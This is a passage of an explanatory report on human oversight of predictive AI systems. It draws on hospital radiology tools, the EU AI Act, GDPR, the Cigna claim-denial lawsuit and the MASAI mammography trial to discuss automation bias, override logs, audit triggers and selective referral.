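- Each of the hospital's twelve radiologists used to see four or five false flags a month and now sees about five, so nobody notices a change.
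- The radiologists write correct reports but may not record that the tool was wrong. In the department that Gaube and colleagues describe, they have to document only clinically significant disagreements.
- The senior radiologist audits the signed reports and finds nothing wrong, because her colleagues have already corrected the tool's mistakes.
- The safety officer sees the monthly total rise from 54 to 61, which is well within normal variation. A separate count for each scanner would look more suspicious, but the officer can make one only if the records include the scanner.

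Some problems produce no warning. If a scan never reaches the tool's server, it gets no flag, and a tired radiologist may assume the tool found nothing. At night, an outside company may read the scans, possibly with a different AI system, and its staff may not know where to report an error.

Assigning more overseers does not necessarily improve oversight. Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers and identified a risk that responsibility would become diffuse. Similarly, a hospital's senior radiologist and safety officer could each assume that the other had called the vendor.

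### A role that one person can hold

The hospital could close most of these gaps by making one person answerable for the tool and writing down what the job involves. The numbers below are illustrative, and other settings would need different ones.

The overseer is a named senior radiologist, and a named deputy has the same powers when she is away. Neither should be someone who chose the tool, and their managers should not judge them by how much the department uses it. The role covers every head scan that the tool checks for bleeding, including those read by the outside company. If the hospital later wants to use the tool to detect strokes, the overseer has to approve a separate test first.

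Radiologists reading scans should keep as much time per scan as they had before the department introduced the tool. The tool's result differs from the final report about 66 times a month (54 false flags and 12 missed bleeds). At one minute each, logging these cases takes the whole department just over an hour a month.

The overseer rereads all 66 scans. She also rereads a random 60 on which the tool and the radiologist agreed, because both may have missed the same bleed. At five minutes a scan, this takes ten and a half hours a month, which the department has to set aside in the rota. If she finds no errors in the 60, the error rate among scans on which the two agree is probably below 5%. Finding none in a year, or 720 scans, would lower that limit to about 0.4%.

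The overseer needs the tool's original output for every scan, monthly counts for each scanner, and advance notice of software updates. She also needs the authority to act on what she finds. She or her deputy can switch the tool off the same day, for one scanner or the whole hospital, but needs the committee's agreement to switch it back on. Any radiologist can override a flag without permission. Because the tool moves suspected bleeds to the front of the queue, the hospital needs another way to order the scans when it is off, such as by the referring doctor's assessment of urgency.

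An entry in the override log might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scan | No. 20417, scanner 3, 12 May, 02:40 |
| Tool's output | Version 2.3: suspected bleeding, probability 0.81 |
| Radiologist's decision | Flag set aside, no bleeding reported |
| Reason | The bright spot is a calcification, which also appears on a scan from 2023 |
| Does the tool use this information? | No, it sees only the current scan |
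| Later outcome | Repeat scan on 13 May showed no bleeding |
| Overseer's review | Agreed, 20 May. Second calcification from scanner 3 this month |

Software can compare each of the model's flags with the signed report and open an entry whenever they disagree, so the hospital shouldn't rely on people to remember to start one. The radiologist then only has to add the reason for the disagreement. If 26 of the month's 66 entries have no reason, the overseer knows that radiologists are skipping this step.

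The overseer also needs to know in advance what should make her act, because it is easy to explain away each bad month as it comes.

| Trigger | Who acts, and when | Action |
|---|---|---|
| A scan has no result after ten minutes | Reading radiologist, immediately | Treats the scan as unchecked and reports the fault to IT |
| The tool misses a bleed and the patient comes to harm | Overseer, the same day | Looks for similar scans and decides whether to suspend the tool for them |
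| One scanner produces 15 or more false flags in a month | Overseer, within two days | Checks the scanner's settings and recent updates |
| The hospital has 70 or more false flags in a month | Overseer and safety officer, within a week | Look for a common cause and call the vendor |
| The tool misses 20 or more bleeds in a month | Overseer, the same day | Suspends the tool until somebody finds the cause |
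| The vendor updates the software | Safety officer, before the update goes live | Tests the new version on past scans with known results |
| More than one log entry in ten has no reason | Head of department, within a month | Finds out whether the radiologists have enough time |

If the tool's accuracy did not change, each of the two hospital-wide monthly counts would reach its limit by chance about once in four years. The count for at least one of the eight scanners would reach its limit of 15 about once in two or three years. The faulty scanner's count in the example would reach 15 in nearly two months out of five, so the overseer would probably investigate it within a few months. With a lower limit, she would find the fault sooner but would also investigate more scanners that have nothing wrong with them.

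Finally, somebody has to check the overseer. Under SS1/23, a bank's internal auditors verify that the validators have the experience, standing and incentives to give an unbiased opinion. The hospital could ask a radiologist from elsewhere to reread 30 of the overseer's audited scans every six months, without seeing her conclusions. The quality team could check whether she acted on every trigger in time. It should also ask what happened the last time she wanted to suspend the tool, because if a manager talked her out of it, she doesn't have that power in practice.

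### Roles on paper and in practice

A policy that assigns a role is not evidence that anybody performs it, just as the forecasting companies' claims to record their reasons were not evidence that they did so effectively. Gaube and colleagues warn that productivity targets can also undermine a role, regardless of the job description.

British banks should have good evidence about their own arrangements, because the Prudential Regulation Authority expects them to assess themselves against SS1/23 at least once a year. They report the results to their boards but do not routinely send them to the regulator, so outsiders cannot easily compare one bank with another.

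American Banker cites a 2026 Deloitte report in which nearly three quarters of companies planned to deploy autonomous AI agents within two years, but only 21% had a mature governance model for them. Companies may govern prediction models better, which many have used for much longer.

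## What does the law require, and who answers when the check fails?

An American bank that ignores SR 26-2 will not face supervisory criticism for that alone. The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, will soon require a lender that uses AI to score applicants to assign a competent person to oversee the system. For high-risk systems, the Act divides responsibilities between providers, who develop a system or sell it under their own name, and deployers, the organisations that use it.

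### What the AI Act asks of makers and users

Providers must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people assigned to this must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies
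- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop the system safely, with a button or a similar procedure.

Under Article 26, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026). Before first using a system, some deployers must also describe their oversight measures in an assessment of its effect on fundamental rights. The German engineering association VDE lists further duties, such as suspending the system if risks or malfunctions arise.

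Under these two articles, the software company must give the lender a way to override a score and must explain where the model is weak. The lender must find an employee who understands credit and let her override scores. Neither article sets a maximum caseload. "Necessary support" could reasonably include enough time, but a lender and a regulator may disagree about how much time is enough.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for automation bias. The provider must enable awareness of the bias, but the deployer controls the caseloads and targets that encourage it. Awareness is also a modest goal, since the students who guessed an AI's error rate almost correctly still followed much of its wrong advice.

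An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, as the National Law Review reported that month. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that the EU safety laws listed in Annex I already cover.

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Suppose each reviewer accepts 30% of false matches. If their mistakes are independent, both will accept only 9%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the share stays at 30%. Requiring two confirmations also means rejecting more true matches. If each reviewer independently rejects 10%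 of them, 19% will fail to get both confirmations.

EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A false match in these areas can deprive someone of their liberty, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most.

### What compliance would involve

Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA (2025), has published a non-binding guide to Article 14. The guide recommends training and a "forced error" mode, in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs, to counter automation bias. In one example, software for a smart insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to notice the mistake and enter the right dose.

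The forced error mode resembles the planted threats in airport X-ray images, but AESIA wants it to work only in test environments, because a deliberate error in live use could lead to a real one. Staff would therefore usually know they were being tested, and would probably catch more errors than in normal work. The guide also sets no pass mark. It suggests 32 items of documentation, including manuals that describe the forced error mode, but none of the items is a record of how staff performed.

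For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person validate every action, even when there are many. For example, a public official would examine each family's application for aid and set the final amount. This works well for 20 applications a day, but an official with 200 might approve them with little scrutiny.

A European standard should eventually give companies more detailed instructions. If the Commission accepts it as a harmonised standard, providers that follow it can presume that they comply with the parts of the Act it covers. Part 1 of the standard was originally meant to cover human oversight, logging and transparency. The May 2026 draft of Part 1, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), covers only logging, and oversight now has its own part, prEN 18229-3. DIN, the German standards body, published the English draft of that part, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026),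 on 7 August and invited comments until 7 October.

The table of contents that DIN provides suggests that the draft standard is more demanding than the Spanish guide. It lists sections on how quickly a person must be able to react, what to do when overseers have too much work, and how to test for automation bias. For biometric systems, the draft covers how to prevent unreviewed identifications by technical means and how to keep reviewers independent of each other. These contents could still change before the standard becomes final.

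*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight. An inspector can test whether a stop button works, but it is harder to test whether an employee will press it at the right moment, because that depends on her training, her workload and how the last person who pressed it was treated.

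### When does a person's involvement count?

An older European rule, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right, with several exceptions, not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. This gives companies a reason to put a person in the process even if that person does little. A lender that automatically rejects applicants might try to avoid the rule by having an employee click "confirm".

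Ben Green considers this a serious loophole. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he observes that, read literally, such laws let any nominal human involvement take a decision outside their scope. Regulators have tried to prevent that reading. European data-protection authorities want the involvement to be meaningful and "rather than just a token gesture", and the ICO has said that rubber-stamping a decision does not take it outside Article 22. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the outcome.

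Some guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. But the agreement rate is a poor measure of whether reviewers are checking. If a model is right 98% of the time, a perfect reviewer will agree with it 98% of the time, and so will a careless one who changes two in every 100 predictions at random. To tell them apart, a regulator needs to see which predictions each reviewer changed and why.

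The EU's Court of Justice narrowed the loophole in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency whose scores lenders used to decide whether to grant loans. The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. Having a loan officer formally make the decision may therefore not keep the score outside Article 22 if the officer almost always refuses applicants with low scores.

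The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 takes a similar approach. A decision is solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, and anyone judging this must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling. The Act sets no minimum review time or disagreement rate for involvement to count as meaningful. An employee's involvement would probably count if she compares a loan applicant's payslips with the model's inputs and can approve the loan herself, but probably not if she confirms 500 refusals in a morning, even with the same job title and the same option to approve.

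### Green's case against the requirement

Green surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world that require or recommend human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, 14 stress that people must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches share two flaws.

Green's first objection is that most research shows people cannot do what the policies expect of them. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and explanations often fail to help. Police in London, for instance, believed a facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. The seven stricter policies don't define "meaningful" precisely, and Green doubts that their usual elements (power to override, an understanding of the algorithm and attention to all relevant information) would improve decisions.

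He then argues that the requirement does harm because it makes faulty systems look safe. Detroit police arrested a man because of a wrong match from a facial recognition system that, by the police chief's own account, was wrong 96% of the time. If a detective reviewed 100 such matches, rejected nine in ten of the wrong ones and kept all four of the right ones, the detective would be doing far better than most overseers. Yet about ten of the fourteen remaining suspects would still be innocent, and not using the system would protect them better than requiring a human check.

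Green finds the same problem in *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about a risk score called COMPAS. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider the score as long as they kept their discretion, and upheld the sentence partly because it would have been the same without the score. Green calls this reasoning circular, because a score can improve sentencing only if it changes some sentences. The criticism is a little unfair to the court, since a score can change the outcome in a few close cases without deciding the others. But a judge's discretion would not make a poor score more accurate in those close cases.

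Instead of relying on the person at the end of the process, Green wants agencies to justify an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency would first ask whether the use is so objectionable that it should be banned outright, which is his view of facial recognition by police. It would then consider how much the decision depends on individual circumstances and how trustworthy the algorithm is:

| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
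|---|---|---|
| Less trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only people, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps | Only people |
| More trustworthy algorithm | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, unless rigorous research shows that the algorithm helps |

If people will work with the algorithm, the agency would need evidence that the combination works. This evidence would come from experiments, first with laypeople and then with the staff who would use the algorithm. The agency would publish its reasons, and the public or an elected body would have to approve them. Green's model for this is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments need the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

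The proposal puts responsibility on the people who choose the system, but it would be slow. A council that had to approve every department's sorting rules would soon approve them without reading them, so Green limits the process to high-stakes uses.

Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a particular prediction, so his criticism does not extend to an analyst who reviews a year of outcomes and has a model withdrawn. Article 14 covers some of that analyst's work, since it requires that people be able to detect anomalies and unexpected performance. Green himself wants agencies to keep tracking overrides after launch.

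### Keep the duty, but test it first

The economist Johannes Walter shares many of Green's doubts but wants to keep human oversight where it works. In *Human Oversight Done Right*, Walter (2023) proposed that the AI Act should require a test of the overseers for every high-risk use. The simplest version would compare outcomes under human oversight with what would have happened had nobody intervened. An article in The Parliament Magazine similarly proposed including randomised controlled trials in the assessment that a high-risk system must pass before launch.

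Article 14 does not require a trial of whether oversight prevents harm. The draft standard's section on testing for automation bias might introduce a form of this requirement, but a test for one bias would cover much less.

Such a test could easily give the wrong result. An overseer may pass by reducing errors when a fifth of the predictions are wrong, yet add errors in daily use if only one in twenty is wrong. Testers should therefore measure her hit rate and false alarm rate, and use them to calculate the result for the error rate the organisation expects in practice. Even this estimate is optimistic, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

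It is also unclear what should happen after a failed test. Walter suggests that the Act should then limit or prohibit human oversight. The article in The Parliament Magazine argues that nobody should use a system in its current form if it shows biases that its overseers cannot prevent. Each answer suits a different failure. If a bail algorithm is accurate and judges make it worse, a court could restrict their overrides. If a facial recognition system is usually wrong and detectives don't notice, removing the detectives would make matters worse.

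Walter's main evidence for keeping people involved is the Allegheny hotline, where call workers corrected many wrong scores. Green explicitly rejects simply removing human oversight and leaving algorithms to operate alone, although Walter describes Green as wanting to abandon it altogether. They disagree mainly about what to assume before oversight is tested. Green would assume that it fails until an agency proves otherwise, while Walter considers it worth having in principle and would drop it where tests show it doesn't help.

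The best argument for the legal duty is that a person can easily notice some decisive facts that the model has no data on, such as a fire in the apartment it is valuing. No practical redesign will give the model a variable for every such event, so someone has to be there with the power to act, even if that person should leave most predictions alone. A low success rate in correcting ordinary errors does not refute this argument, but it suggests that the overseer's job should be narrower than reviewing every decision, with overrides limited to cases where she can point to a specific fact.

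The duty under Article 26 could also help the overseer inside the organisation. Her requests for fewer cases or for permission to stop the system are usually expensive to grant, but she can point out that a manager who refuses may be putting the company in breach of the law. How much this helps her will depend on enforcement, and nobody has yet had to enforce these duties.

### Who takes the blame?

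When a check fails, the overseer is the easiest person to blame, because her name is on the decision. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish compares people in this position to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the human nearest to an automated system may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the organisation behind it.

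Elish argues that automation spreads control among several people. Designers decide what the machine does, managers decide where to use it and how many people will watch it, and the operator handles whatever is left. But people still expect to find an individual who made a mistake, and the operator was the last person who could have prevented the accident. The operator therefore gets most of the responsibility for a system they barely control. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447.

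The wrongful arrest in Detroit fits this pattern. According to Green, all three companies behind the facial recognition system blamed the police officers who had used it. The police chief blamed a "horrible investigation", and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective had investigated badly, but other people had chosen a system that was nearly always wrong, and they escaped most of the criticism.

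Guidance can unintentionally encourage this result. The AI Act places its oversight duties on providers and deployers, which are usually organisations. But AESIA's explanation of the paragraph on automation bias assigns final responsibility for a prediction or decision to the people who interact with the system. An official who has two minutes per application would have good reason to object to this.

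Elish's argument is weaker when the overseer had real control. If a radiologist has the scan, enough time and full authority, but fails to report obvious bleeding because the tool did not flag it, she is at least partly responsible. A fair inquiry would examine whether she could have noticed the error in the time available, what she could have done about it, and who decided how much time she had.

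### The 1.2-second reviews at Cigna

The American health insurer Cigna is a useful test case because it is accused mainly of reviewing claims too quickly. Its review process, called PxDx (short for "procedure-to-diagnosis"), compares treatments with preset criteria to decide whether to pay claims. This is simpler than a model that predicts risk, but a doctor is supposed to take responsibility for the denials in much the same way.

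In a lawsuit that began in 2023, patients allege that Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 requests in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. They say the doctors rejected claims in batches of hundreds or thousands without opening the files. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) summarises these allegations. The insurance broker NFP's *Court Allows Lawsuit Over AI Use in Benefit Denials to Proceed* (2025) notes that the figures come from a report by the news organisation ProPublica.

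At that speed, 300,000 reviews take 100 hours, and a batch of 1,000 takes 20 minutes. At five minutes per claim, the reviews would have taken 25,000 hours, which is two months of full-time work for nearly 80 doctors. If the allegation is true, the doctors had too many claims to check individual patients' needs, and training about automation bias would not have changed that.

In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denied that its decisions on the patients' claims broke the federal law on employee benefits and that PxDx is an "algorithm". It had earlier argued that the patients had failed to make a case in four attempts (Hilton, *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials*).

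Part of Cigna's defence has succeeded. A Cigna medical officer said that patients receive a separate letter whenever PxDx leads to a denial, and that three of the six plaintiffs had no such letter. Those three offered no contrary evidence, so the US District Court for the Eastern District of California found that PxDx had not reviewed their claims. Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court's Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that the judge also dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for denied benefits, but allowed them to try again.

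The judge let some of the plaintiffs continue with claims that Cigna had breached its duties to them and competed unfairly. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that he did so because Cigna itself requires a human doctor to evaluate whether care is needed. The plaintiffs also rely on a California law that allows only a competent licensed physician to deny care as medically unnecessary.

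So far, the case does not fit Elish's argument very closely, because the patients are suing the company and not the doctors who signed the denials. If the allegations are true, the doctors' main function was to make automatic denials look like medical decisions, which is closer to Green's second objection. The case could still come to fit Elish's argument better, since the company can always say that its doctors were free to open the files. The strength of that defence would depend on what would have happened to a doctor who opened 50 files a day and left the rest for the next day.

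By August 2026, only two of those six plaintiffs remained in the case. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the two sides report that Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that its witnesses are also testifying in a similar case in Connecticut. They propose that the plaintiffs ask on 29 October 2026 to represent other patients as a class. The trial is currently scheduled for 30 November 2027, two days before the AI Act's oversight duties begin to apply in Europe.

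## What can a person still check when the model predicts better than they do?

The AI Act will require deployers to appoint competent overseers, but a competent overseer can still predict less accurately than the model. Her most natural check is to form her own estimate and see whether the model agrees. This check gets weaker as the model improves. Suppose she is right about 70% of yes-or-no cases and her mistakes are independent of the model's. If the model is right 80% of the time, the two would disagree in 380 of 1,000 cases on average, and the model would be wrong in 140 of those. If the model is right 95% of the time, they would disagree in 320 cases, and the model would be wrong in 35.

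| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Model right | Overseer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 420 | 210 | 210 |
| 90% | 340 | 270 | 70 |
| 98% | 308 | 294 | 14 |

With the best model, she would have to investigate 308 disagreements to find 14 errors. She would miss the model's other six errors because she made the same mistakes herself. These figures assume that her errors are independent of the model's, which is optimistic, since a good model's remaining errors are probably often in cases that people find hard too.

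### Doctors who work with a language model

In the 2024 trial of open-ended diagnosis mentioned earlier, physicians who could consult GPT-4 did hardly better than those who could not. The model alone scored 92%, so the physicians with access to it would have done far better by copying its answers.

Later trials are somewhat more encouraging. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) cites one in which GPT-4 modestly improved physicians' performance on patient-care tasks, and newer evidence that the benefit may depend on training doctors to use AI or on how doctor and model work together.

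In one experiment, 13 Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In some consultations, chosen at random, an AI assistant followed the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the correct one was among them 75% of the time with the assistant and 62% without it. Their first choice was correct 57% of the time with the assistant and 48% without it, but this difference was not statistically significant. The unassisted doctors were not allowed to look anything up, so the assistant would probably help less in an ordinary practice. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

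The assistant also ran during the unassisted consultations without showing the doctor its suggestions. When the diagnosis it favoured was wrong, 39% of unassisted doctors made the same wrong diagnosis, compared with 56% of doctors who saw its suggestion. The difference could be due to chance. But the 39% is still a problem, because in those consultations even an independent second opinion would have seemed to confirm the model's error.

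### Why sharing every decision can disappoint

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) hired 180 professional radiologists to assess chest X-rays. The radiologists saw each image alone or with an AI system's probabilities for various diseases, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included vital signs, laboratory results and the treating doctor's notes on why the patient needed an X-ray. The AI never had this information because privacy rules kept it out of the training data.

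The AI was more accurate than almost two thirds of the radiologists. Its predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability was close to 0 or 1, but less accurate when the prediction was uncertain, so they brought no improvement on average. Having the patient's clinical history did improve the radiologists' average accuracy. Most of the diseases have no definitive test, so the researchers used the combined judgement of five specialists as the right answer.

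The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions, but not far enough. They also treated those predictions as independent of their own readings, although both came from the same image. Suppose half of the patients who get a certain X-ray have pneumonia, and a faint shadow raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. The radiologist and the AI each estimate 67% from this shadow. If they had used separate evidence, the combined odds would be 4 to 1, or 80%, but because they used the same evidence, the probability is still 67%. A radiologist who counts the shadow twice and treats patients above 75% would treat this one by mistake.

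According to Agarwal and colleagues, giving the AI too little weight would by itself only reduce its benefit, but counting the same evidence twice can make a radiologist less accurate than she would be alone. The radiologists also took longer when they had the AI's predictions. The researchers conclude that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who does not see its prediction, unless training or better design can correct these mistakes.

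An invented example with 1,000 X-rays shows why dividing the work can be better than sharing it. The table gives the number of correct answers.

| | AI alone | Radiologist alone | Radiologist with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 cases where the AI is confident | 679 | 616 | 651 |
| 300 cases where the AI is uncertain | 195 | 234 | 222 |
| All cases | 874 | 850 | 873 |

If the AI decides the first 700 cases and a radiologist decides the other 300 without its help, they get 913 right. That is 40 more than when the radiologist reads all 1,000 with the AI's help, and the radiologist reads 700 fewer cases.

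Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, summarise a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination usually beat both when people were more accurate than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate. The studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall effect, so the pattern may not hold for newer systems.

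### How selective referral works

Selective referral puts this division of work into practice. A hospital could set it up as follows:

1. Collect past cases with known outcomes, and have radiologists assess them without seeing the model's predictions.
2. Group the cases by the model's stated probability. In each group, compare how often the model was right with how often the radiologists were.
3. Set a threshold so that radiologists get the groups where they do better by enough to justify their time. If a missed disease does more harm than a needless test, compare the harm instead of the number of errors.
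4. Route each new case according to the threshold. If the past cases show that the model's prediction makes radiologists less accurate, hide it from them.
5. Have radiologists assess a random sample of the cases that the model decided alone, again without its predictions, and compare both with the outcomes.

The sample in the last step has to be fairly large. In the example, the AI is wrong in 3% of the cases it decides. An audit of 300 such cases, spread over several months, should find about 9 errors, or about 18 if the error rate has doubled. A hospital that investigates whenever it finds 15 or more would detect a doubling about four times in five and raise a false alarm about one time in 25. An audit of 20 cases would usually find no more than one error, whether or not the error rate had doubled.

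In *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, Toma and Yusupov (2026) object that automating routine cases leaves people with only the hardest ones and erodes their skills, an objection similar to Bainbridge's. Their opinion paper does not measure this effect, but a hospital could guard against it by using the audit as practice, since the audit gives radiologists some ordinary cases to read on their own.

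### The Swedish screening trial

The largest test of selective referral is MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial mentioned earlier. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in Swedish screening. In MASAI, software decided which mammograms needed a second reader, and at least one radiologist still read each mammogram.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or ordinary double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave nearly every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which made up about 7% of examinations. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, they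 could also display marks on suspicious areas, but the researchers told them to read the image without the marks first.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report the final results, on interval cancers, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*. An interval cancer is diagnosed after a clear screening result, before the next round or within two years. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the number in each group.

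| | AI-supported | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled for further tests | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |

The AI-supported group had 83 more recalls and 76 more cancers detected, so it had only seven more false alarms. This is strong evidence that the hospitals could cut nearly half of the readings without finding fewer cancers.

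The evidence on interval cancers is less conclusive. Lund University presents the 12% drop as a further benefit, but the confidence interval runs from 35% fewer cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it narrowly did.

Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity, the share of all cancers (including interval cancers) that screening found, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, or 338 of 420 in the AI group. Most of the rise comes from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If all of these would otherwise have appeared within two years, the AI group should have had about 76 fewer interval cancers, but it had only 11 fewer. Many of the others may be cancers that a later screening would have found, in which case earlier treatment might help. Some may never have caused harm. Longer follow-up should help to distinguish the two.

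The radiologists often disagreed with the AI. The researchers had told them to recall every woman whose score was in roughly the top 1%, unless the finding was obviously a false alarm, but they recalled only 39% of these women. Hernström and colleagues see this as a sign that it is important for radiologists to make the final decision. The radiologists' decisions kept the number of recalls down, but the recall figures alone do not show how many of the flagged women who were not recalled had cancer.

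MASAI can't separate the effect of the referral rule from that of the scores and marks, because the AI group had all three. It also had no group without radiologists. Gommers, quoted in The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*, said that the study does not support replacing health-care professionals with AI. The trial used one AI system, one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists. England has started a larger £10 million trial of AI-aided screening, due to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026).

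### Confident errors

Selective referral depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. If the model is wrong but confident, it does not refer the case to a person. The kidney-disease model gave a single answer for each patient, and about three quarters of those answers were wrong. It would have referred nobody if the rule had been to refer patients with more than one possible answer.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares two versions of an AI system that also scores mammograms from 1 to 10. The older version gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers, which screening had missed. The newer version gave the top score to 94% of the cancers found at screening, but its share for interval cancers was almost unchanged. With either version, MASAI's rule would have assigned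 only one human reader to more than half of the interval cancers.

A second reader would not have caught all of the interval cancers. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening images of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. They found visible signs of cancer in 37 cases (31%) and none in the other 82, even in hindsight.

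A lower threshold for referral would refer more cases but would still miss the model's most confident errors. It makes more sense to also refer cases for reasons that do not depend on the model's confidence, such as an unusual combination of inputs. The random audit can then show whether confident errors have become more common.

### Output that looks right

Text is harder to check than a score such as 8 out of 10 because it can persuade people by being well written. Recchia and colleagues asked 192 people to answer difficult questions outside their expertise with the help of a version of GPT-4 that was right 75% of the time. The participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of them first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This helped when the model was wrong, but gave no advantage overall.

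In a second study, participants read longer answers and then researched them online. They became more confident in the answers, including the wrong ones. People who look for support for a plausible claim can often find some, so participants may have believed they were checking the answers when they were only finding support for them.

The researchers also reanalysed data from earlier work that had been more optimistic about people's ability to supervise models, and found that the participants had probably done well partly because they knew things the model didn't. A person can beat both the model and her own unaided score by answering the questions she knows and accepting the model's answers to the rest. She can do this without recognising any errors in the model's reasoning, and the advantage shrinks as models learn more.

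Software poses a similar problem. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the checks fail, and sometimes had a silent defect that the checks missed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the silent defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran only general checks or misread the evidence. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that some treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct.

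A check is worth doing only if a wrong answer is likely to fail it. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are wrong and every right one passes the check. If 90% of the wrong ones also pass, 9.1% of the outputs that pass are wrong, which is barely better than the original 10%. If only 20% of the wrong ones pass, the figure falls to 2.2%.

An overseer learns little about whether a prediction is right by confirming that the model's reasons for it are sensible, because a wrong prediction could come with equally good reasons. If a language model forecasts that a shop's sales will fall by 8% and explains why, she learns more by checking whether it used sales figures from the right shop and the right year.

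### What an outperformed person can still verify

A person can check whether a sales model's inputs are correct without being better at forecasting sales. Similarly, an overseer who could never match a model's diagnoses can still notice that an X-ray belongs to a different patient. She can do this because she has access to the original records, and the model's accuracy on correct inputs is no substitute for checking them.

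She can also check whether anyone has tested the model for its present use. Toma and Yusupov mention X-ray classifiers that were trained on patients of mixed ages and fail badly on children's wrists, because growing bones look different. Someone who knows this can withhold a child's X-ray from such a model even if she can't read the X-ray herself. The model's high average accuracy doesn't justify using it on the child, because that average comes from other patients.

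Facts the model lacks are useful even when the model is better overall. The radiologists became more accurate when they saw the clinical history, although most of them were less accurate than the AI. A developer can remove this advantage by adding the history to the model's inputs, so the overseer needs to know which inputs the current version uses.

A person can also count outcomes without being good at predicting them. An analyst who knows nothing about mammograms can compare 82 interval cancers with 93 and work out whether chance could explain the difference. The overseer needs statistics and complete records for this kind of check, and she is no less qualified to do it when the model is more accurate.

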